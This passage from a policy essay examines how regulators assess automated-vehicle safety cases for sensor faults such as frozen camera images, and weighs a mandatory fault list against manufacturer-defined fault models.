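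Claim 3 is the weakest. The monitor in this example checks for identical images, and the engineers tested it by injecting identical images. But a different bug could freeze the picture early in the camera's processing, and a later stage could then add slightly different noise to every copy. No two images would match, so the monitor would miss every such freeze. If these made up a tenth of real freezes, the monitor would miss at least 10% of all freezes instead of 1%, and the failure rate could be ten times the budget.

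Claim 4 has the same weakness. The policy only has to handle freezes that the monitor misses, which may be unusual. The noise that makes the monitor miss a freeze could also make the policy treat the old image as live, so the policy might rely on the camera more than it did in the 299 runs. The multiplication is valid only if claim 4 was tested on the kind of freeze that the monitor misses.

Collecting this evidence on the road would take too long. If a camera freezes once in 10,000 hours, a fleet would have to drive nearly three million hours to encounter 299 freezes, which would take 100 cars driving ten hours a day more than eight years. The practical alternative is to use the camera's design to list each stage at which the picture could stop updating, inject a freeze at every one, and run both the monitor and the policy on the results.

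Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the GTR would automatically expose this gap. The developer has documented the toolchain, described the fallback and justified the number of tests, so a hurried assessor might accept the case. To find the flaw, the assessor would have to notice that the fault model, the monitor and the monitor's test all rely on the same assumption about what a freeze looks like.

### The case for and against a mandatory fault list

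Regulators could reduce this dependence on the assessor by prescribing some of the faults. Consumer Reports makes much of the case for this in its comments, although it doesn't propose a list of sensor faults. It argues that the GTR's benchmark, comparison with a "competent and careful human driver", is insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and NHTSA can check. It also warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the system is safe enough.

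A developer who knows that the policy fails when radar data arrive late has a reason to leave that fault out of the safety case, and a reader may not notice. A common list of faults would make the omission obvious. It would also let a city compare two robotaxi companies that both claim their vehicles can survive a frozen camera. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it. The question was about detecting and responding to people and objects, not about broken sensors, so the result supports a common test in general more than any particular list of faults.

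Authorities have some experience injecting faults themselves. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, the approval authority simulates the failure of at least one unit by feeding in false signals, but it doesn't test several failures at once. It could therefore test a frozen camera, but not one combined with a lidar that fails to detect a pedestrian.

In the UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, OICA, which represents vehicle makers, and CLEPA, which represents suppliers, praise the safety-case approach for ensuring high levels of safety while keeping flexibility for innovation. There are also technical reasons to favor it over mandating the same faults for every vehicle. A lidar fault is irrelevant to a car without lidar. A fixed fault intensity is also hard to justify, because the longest sensor freeze a car can tolerate depends on its speed and braking.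 The same mandatory freeze could be too easy on a dry road and beyond what the camera alone can support on a damp one.

A stronger objection to a published list of faults is that a developer can train a learned policy on those faults until it passes, without making it better at handling anything else. Regulators also update rules slowly, so a list might omit the faults of new sensors. GRVA, the UN working party that drafted the two instruments, spent about five years on them.

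These objections are persuasive against a list that replaces the safety case, but much less so against a short list that adds to it. The list could define types of fault by how they change the data the policy receives, such as by freezing or delaying it, and leave the developer to calculate the intensity from the car's speed and braking. An assessor could then choose undisclosed scenes, start times and random seeds, which would make it harder to train to the test. The developer of a car without a given sensor would skip that sensor's faults and explain how the remaining sensors cover the same hazard.

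The remaining disagreement is partly about whether assessors already catch such omissions. They could test this by taking several systems whose safety cases had passed review, putting them on a hardware bench, and injecting a few common faults that the developers hadn't been told about. If the systems coped, a mandatory list would add cost and little safety. If several of them drove through the crossing, reviewers would have missed faults that a one-page list could have included.
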